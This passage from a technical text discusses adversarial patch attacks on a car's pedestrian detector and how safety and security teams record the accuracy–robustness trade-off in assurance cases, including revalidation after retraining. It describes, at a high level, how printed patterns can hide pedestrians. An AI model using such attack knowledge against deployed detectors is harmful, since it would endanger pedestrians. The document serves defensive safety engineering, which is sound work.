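For models A and B, the formula gives a break-even point of about 2% attacked frames. The actual miss rates give the 5.4% calculated earlier, because model B still misses many pedestrians under attack. Raff and colleagues' assumptions therefore favor robust models, which makes their argument stronger. If one frame in 10,000 were attacked, using model B alone would be justified only if missing a pedestrian in an attacked frame were at least about 570 times as harmful as missing one in an ordinary frame.

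Raff and colleagues also recommend restricting who may use a model, adding rules written by people, retraining the model regularly so that attacks stop working, and having experts check a random sample of inputs to estimate $p$. In most of the eight published cases they review, such controls would have been enough, or the attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal.

None of the eight cases involves driving, and some of these controls don't work on a public road, where anyone can walk in front of a car without registering first. Retraining helps, although the company has to test the new model before releasing it. Random checks are useful too. If experts found no attacks in 30,000 randomly chosen frames, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than one frame in 10,000 involved an attack. But that result only covers the past, and a single pattern could become popular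 within weeks.

Raff and colleagues' exceptions also fit cars rather well. They consider attacks that cause a wrong prediction realistic when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model. They recommend robust models when a company ships its model to users, because a motivated attacker can then take the product apart and study it. The antivirus case was one example, and cars with emergency braking are another, since every buyer receives a copy of the detector. They also expect attacks on models to become relatively more attractive as companies improve the rest of their security.

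The best objection to applying their calculation to the detector is that the harm per missed frame can easily be hundreds of times higher under attack. Scattered ordinary misses do little harm, while misses caused by a patch can last until it is too late to brake. A factor of 570 is therefore plausible, though it would sound absurd if both errors led to the same collision. The objection is weaker if many ordinary misses also persist.

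The commercial sign study supports both sides. Most attacks failed, as Raff and colleagues would expect, but the few that succeeded did so every time. For a braking system, it would be reasonable to start with radar and other layers that also improve ordinary safety. The company should drop the robust model only if these layers still protect pedestrians when the attacker knows how they work.

### Where the conflict goes

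Suppose a car has $n$ channels that can each report a pedestrian, and it brakes if at least $k$ of them do. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to suppress $n - k + 1$ channels. To fake one, the attacker has to fool $k$. The two numbers always add up to $n + 1$:

| Braking rule | Channels to defeat to hide a pedestrian | Channels to defeat to fake one |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two | 1 | 2 |
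| Either of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |

Changing the rule without adding channels only moves protection from one hazard to the other. Three channels protect the car against both hazards better than one does, but only if each channel takes a separate attack to fool. If one pattern fools two camera networks, they count as a single channel.

Adding a layer can therefore remove the conflict if the layer supplies information that isn't in the camera image, such as a radar echo. If the layer only processes the same image again, the conflict mostly remains. The trade-off between detecting pedestrians in ordinary images and detecting them in attacked ones then depends on the monitor's threshold, the weight in a mixture, or the number of false alarms the company will accept.

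Moving the conflict can still be worthwhile. In the switching example, the monitor could flag up to half of all ordinary frames by mistake without breaking the 2% limit, so the team could set a low threshold and catch more attacks with little downside. The team could also change the threshold in an afternoon if a new pattern appeared. The safety and security teams would have to approve that change together and record it in the assurance case, where they also have to justify treating the layers as independent. Otherwise, a software engineer who gets complaints about false alarms may raise the threshold without anyone noticing that the car now misses more pedestrians with patches.

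## Recording the decision in an assurance case and keeping it valid after retraining

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, secure or both. In the detector's assurance case, the company records how many ordinary misses it accepted in return for better protection against attackers, and why, so that people outside the training team can question the decision. After retraining, the company has to check the case again, because the evidence describes a network the car no longer uses.

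### What an assurance case contains

The brake command is a simple example. With a dedicated chip for the authentication code, the command takes 45 ms, and the limit is 50 ms. The case would contain:

- a *claim*, such as "every brake command arrives within 50 ms";
- an *argument* that connects the claim to the evidence, for example that the total delay is the sum of the delays at each step;
- the *context*, such as the car model and software version;
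- the *assumptions*, which the engineers take as true without proving them here, for example that the network never carries more than a certain amount of traffic;
- the *evidence*, in this case the timing measurements.

Engineers often draw these elements as linked boxes in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that GSN offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Some teams also draw the diagram only to document decisions they have already made.

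A newer approach, Assurance 2.0, adds *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be wrong. The team has to answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. For the detector, one defeater would be that attackers can print larger patches than the testers used.

### One case or two linked cases

A company could put safety and security into one assurance case or keep two. Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly argue for a middle course in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*. Teams that work in isolation discover conflicts late, when changes are expensive. But no unified method has become widely used, and Johnson and Kelly think this is because such methods ignore how companies work. For example, security teams are often small and may be unable to attend every meeting a joint analysis requires.

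Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers may keep a design secret to protect it. A clear safety argument can show attackers where a system is weak. For example, a table of the patch sizes that defeat the detector would be very useful to them.

Under Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), the safety and security teams keep their own processes and experts, but exchange information at agreed points and produce an integrated case. They store their claims and results as linked entries in a computer model. If the security team changes the entry for a vulnerability, the linked hazards are also due for an update. The framework also includes steps for restricting what each team can see.

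For the detector, the exchange could work like this:

| When | The safety team provides | The security team provides |
|---|---|---|
| After the risk analyses | The limit on ordinary misses | The attack set and the limit on misses under attack |
| After each serious training run | The ordinary miss rate of that version | The miss rate under attack of the same version |
| Before release | The ordinary misses that remain | The attacks that still work |
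| When a new attack appears | The effect of a retrained version on ordinary driving | The success rate of the attack and how easily people can copy it |

Johnson and Kelly doubt that an engineer from one field has the overview and authority to judge the effects on the other, but they don't say who should decide. They also present SSAF as a proposal and report no trial of it. *AI Safety and Security* (McDermid, 2025) still describes the two disciplines as poorly integrated.

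The safety case can show that the detector meets the limit on ordinary misses, and a linked security case can show that it meets the limit under attack. Both cases are then complete, but they can still leave out the most important point, which is why the company chose these two limits. That explanation needs a shared section with a named owner.

### Three claims about the detector

Suppose the company chose model B and settled the conflict by limiting emergency braking to 50 km/h, so that only pedestrians within 40 m count. Model B then misses 1.8% of pedestrians in ordinary frames and 35% in attacked ones. The core of the case would consist of three claims:

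| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary frames, the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians within 40 m | A miss rate of 1.8% on images from ordinary driving | The test images resemble the roads where customers drive |
| Under attack, it misses at most 40% | A miss rate of 35% after a search for the worst patch | Attackers use nothing stronger than a printed patch of up to 30 × 30 cm |
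| The balance between the two is justified | Results for every version considered, and the reasons for the choice | Misses under attack are frequent or harmful enough to justify extra ordinary misses |

A complete case would also cover false alarms, the radar and the brakes.

The third claim needs a supporting argument as well as a signature. The company can't justify model B by the total number of misses, because B has fewer only if attacks affect more than 5.4% of frames, and hardly anyone would expect that. It could instead argue that misses caused by a patch do more harm because they persist across frames. A reviewer can test that argument by checking whether ordinary misses also come in long runs.

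*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) treats conflicting criteria for one model as an optimisation problem. Developers repeatedly improve the model and collect evidence until the argument is convincing. Burton expects that many applications will also need a narrower scope or a function that is available less often, as with the 50 km/h limit. But developers can't optimise until someone decides how much each kind of miss counts.

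From their work on SMIRK, Borg and colleagues found that the formula for choosing among trained models contains essential trade-off decisions, so the whole project team has to agree on it. That formula belongs in the evidence for the third claim. The National Academies see a gap in both the science and the practice of understanding trade-offs between qualities such as accuracy, robustness and security, so a reviewer has no established standard for judging whether this evidence is enough.

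### Both results must come from one version

Suppose the safety team tested model A in March, the developers then switched to adversarial training, and the security team tested model B in May. A careless case could combine A's 1% in ordinary frames with B's 35% in attacked ones. These figures would meet even the original limits of 2% and 40% within 50 m, although neither model does. (A car that accepts a detection from either model could achieve both figures, but the case would then have to describe that arrangement.)

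Burton writes the condition for a piece of evidence as

$$E(S, M) \ge VT,$$

where $S$ is the set of test inputs, $M$ is the machine-learning system and $VT$ is the value it has to reach. $M$ includes the trained model and the steps that process its output. If the developers change $M$, the old value of $E$ describes a different system.

The teams can label every result with a checksum of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The label should also include the detector's confidence threshold and the settings of any monitor, because changing these can affect the results even if the weights stay the same.

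### The attack set as an assumption

Burton expresses a safety requirement as a contract between the system and its surroundings:

$$\text{for every input } i: \quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)).$$

Whenever an input satisfies the assumptions $A$, the output must satisfy the guarantees $G$. For the second claim, the assumption is that any manipulation is a printed patch of up to 30 × 30 cm.

If the assumption is false, the contract imposes no requirement. For example, if someone wore a coat covered in an adversarial pattern, the car could hit them without violating the contract. The assumption therefore has to appear in the assurance case, with a reason for the 30 cm and the name of someone who checks whether it still holds. Burton also calls for separate arguments that such assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation.

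Since no detector is right every time, Burton replaces the strict contract with a probability:

$$P(G \text{ holds} \mid A \text{ holds}) \ge AC,$$

where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion. This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Nobody can describe that fully even for ordinary traffic, but engineers can approximate it by collecting images on real roads. To be 95% confident that the ordinary miss rate is below 2% when the measured rate is 1.8%, they need about 13,000 independent images.

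For the second claim, testing on more images makes the 35% figure more precise but doesn't prove that the testers found the worst patches, so the case should state which search methods they used and when.

### How ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS and SMIRK treat attacks

Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800, an informative annex, contains an example argument structure. In the August 2024 draft, ISO based this structure on a pattern for supervised learning, in which developers provide the correct answers for training, and added *assurance claim points*. These are places in the diagram where engineers attach a further argument for trusting an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence.

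These points suit the detector well. The team could attach one to the assumption about patch size, to explain why larger prints are unlikely or what protects people from them. It could attach another to the 35%, to explain why the search for patches was thorough. But attacks don't appear in any of the annex's headings in the draft, so a team that works from the headings alone could leave them out.

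*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed public method for such arguments. It divides the work into six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model, and the team ends each stage by filling in an argument pattern. In the second stage, the team explicitly sets out the trade-offs, assumptions and uncertainties behind the requirements, which would be a good place for the third claim.

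AMLAS starts with safety requirements from an earlier analysis of the whole system, and their correctness is an assumption of the argument. The case therefore includes a limit on misses under attack only if that analysis set one. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness. A limit for patches would fit under robustness, as Burton also suggests, but a team can write robustness requirements that cover only rain and lighting.

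Borg and colleagues show that this can happen in a complete case. They published all 34 documents that AMLAS requires, along with the software. They left out security, which was reasonable for a demonstration that runs only in a simulator. Anyone who adapts the case for a real car has to add a claim about attacks. If the developers use adversarial training to support that claim, they also have to replace SMIRK's published results for ordinary images.

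### When someone publishes a new pattern

Suppose someone posts a pattern online that fits on a 30 × 30 cm patch and hides its wearer from model B in 60% of frames. The second claim is now false. The security team wants a retrained detector in the cars within days, before people start printing the pattern. The safety team wants to test the new detector first, which could take months.

This disagreement also occurs with conventional software. Johnson and Kelly note that several major security patches can appear in less time than it takes to reanalyse a system. But engineers can often limit how much they reanalyse. For example, if they fix an error in the software that checks authentication codes, they can trace which other parts use it and retest those, while the evidence for parts that don't use it, such as the headlamps, remains valid.

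Retraining can change a detector's output for any image, so engineers can't list the situations it won't affect. A detector retrained to resist a new adversarial pattern may miss more people in ordinary rain.

Retraining can also make a model worse for some pedestrians without changing its average miss rate. Suppose model B missed 234 of the 13,000 pedestrians in the test images, and the retrained version also misses 234, so both have a miss rate of 1.8%. The new version may still miss 90 pedestrians whom model B detected. If most of them carry umbrellas, pedestrians with umbrellas are now in more danger, although the first claim still holds. The team has to compare the two versions image by image to notice this.

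### What companies have to do after release

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the period after release, including regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument, data collection from cars on the road and measures against risks found there. One subclause deals with retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) summarises the rule as re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation. The summary mentions no exception for small or urgent changes.

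Regular re-evaluation matters even if nobody retrains the detector, because evidence about attacks can become outdated. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes assurance depend on whether the system still works within its scope, remains effective and has acceptable risks. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), ISO 21448 requires mechanisms for updating cars in the field.

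ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse them and plan how to respond to incidents. It also requires a cybersecurity case, which means many companies will have both a safety case and a cybersecurity case whether or not they adopt Johnson and Kelly's approach.

Two UN regulations make part of this law in places that apply them, such as the European Union and Japan. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system, monitor its vehicles for attacks and deal with serious threats within a reasonable time, which it doesn't define in days. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects approved systems or the safe operation of the car, and keep a record. Emergency braking for pedestrians needs its own approval under Regulation 152,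 so a retrained detector may also need the approval authority's agreement.

A company can comply with both regulations, because a reasonable time can include testing. But neither regulation specifies how many more misses an update may cause in ordinary conditions in order to stop an attack. While the company tests the update, cars on the road still use the old detector, and people wearing the pattern remain at risk.

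### Protecting people in the meantime

Restricting the function can gain time until the new version is ready. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a system that checks whether a car is on a suitable road. If the system's confidence falls below 0.75 for more than a tenth of a second, the car reduces its maximum speed and alerts the driver to take over.

This works for automated driving because a driver can take over. Emergency braking is itself the backup for an inattentive driver. Switching it off would be a poor response to the new pattern because everyone would lose its protection, whereas Model B still detects people wearing the pattern in 40% of frames and everyone else in about 98%.

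A better interim measure would be to let the radar alone trigger a warning or gentle braking. If a pattern instead made cars brake unnecessarily, limiting the braking force for a few weeks could be sensible, even though cars would also brake less hard for real pedestrians.

Interim measures need evidence too. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats every intervention as a new claim about how the system behaves, even one that only restricts it. The company can't collect that evidence in the week after an attack appears, so it should test and approve a few fallback settings, and the conditions for using each one, with the original release. It also needs a way to return to the previous version if a retrained detector performs badly. That version already has test results, but it's still vulnerable to the new pattern.

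### Can the company test only part of the system?

Full revalidation after every retraining may be too expensive and slow. Chen and colleagues describe traditional assurance in those terms, and say that maintaining a case manually is prone to inconsistencies. Even SMIRK, which handles only the simplest conditions, needed a large safety case. If a full revalidation takes three months and a serious new pattern appears every month, the company will never catch up.

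*R-BED* offers a partial answer, since continuous assurance doesn't require constantly rerunning every test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an argument that compares each version with the previous one, using regression tests to check that what used to work still does. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* says retraining is likely to be a common change and suggests planning for it in advance, though the reassessment may be much like the original assessment.

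For the detector, the six stages of AMLAS suggest what the team can keep:

| Stage | After retraining against the new pattern |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Keep, if the car and its use are unchanged |
| 2. Requirements | Keep, unless the limits or the attack set change |
| 3. Data | Check the added images |
| 4. Training | Replace the results |
| 5. Verification of the model | Repeat all tests on ordinary and attacked images |
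| 6. Deployment in the car | Repeat selected tests |

Repeating all of stage 5 is manageable. The test for ordinary misses reuses 13,000 stored images, which a computer can process quickly, so it needs no new driving. Tests under attack take longer because testers must search for new patches against the new weights. They should also repeat the old attacks, since training against one attack can make a model more vulnerable to others.

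Driving takes the most time. If 300 encounters with a dummy take ten minutes each, a single test condition occupies the track for 50 hours. The team could simulate most conditions and drive only those in which the two versions differ most. This carries a risk because, as Borg and colleagues point out, many safety violations don't show up when engineers test the model by itself.

The team could skip most of this revalidation if it could prove that retraining had not changed how the model handles ordinary images. But the National Academies consider methods for verifying neural networks to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The team therefore has to rely on samples, and partial revalidation can miss a problem that full revalidation would find.

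Stored test images also become less useful over time. AMLAS calls for verification data that has not influenced training in any way. If the developers keep retraining until a version passes the same 13,000 images, they gradually fit the detector to those images. The team therefore needs to add new images and keep some hidden from the developers.

Comparing each version only with the previous one also lets small regressions add up. If the team accepts any update that raises the ordinary miss rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points, ten such updates could raise it from 1.8% to 2.8%. Each new version must therefore also meet the fixed limit of 2%.

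A retrained detector can meet both limits and still change the balance between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the new version misses 2.0% of pedestrians in ordinary frames and 39% under attack, including attacks that use the new pattern. Both figures are within the limits, so an automatic check would approve the update, but both are worse than the 1.8% and 35% that the company originally accepted. The update may still be right, because the old version misses 60% of people wearing the new pattern. The people who approved the original balance should make that decision again and record their new reasons under the third claim.
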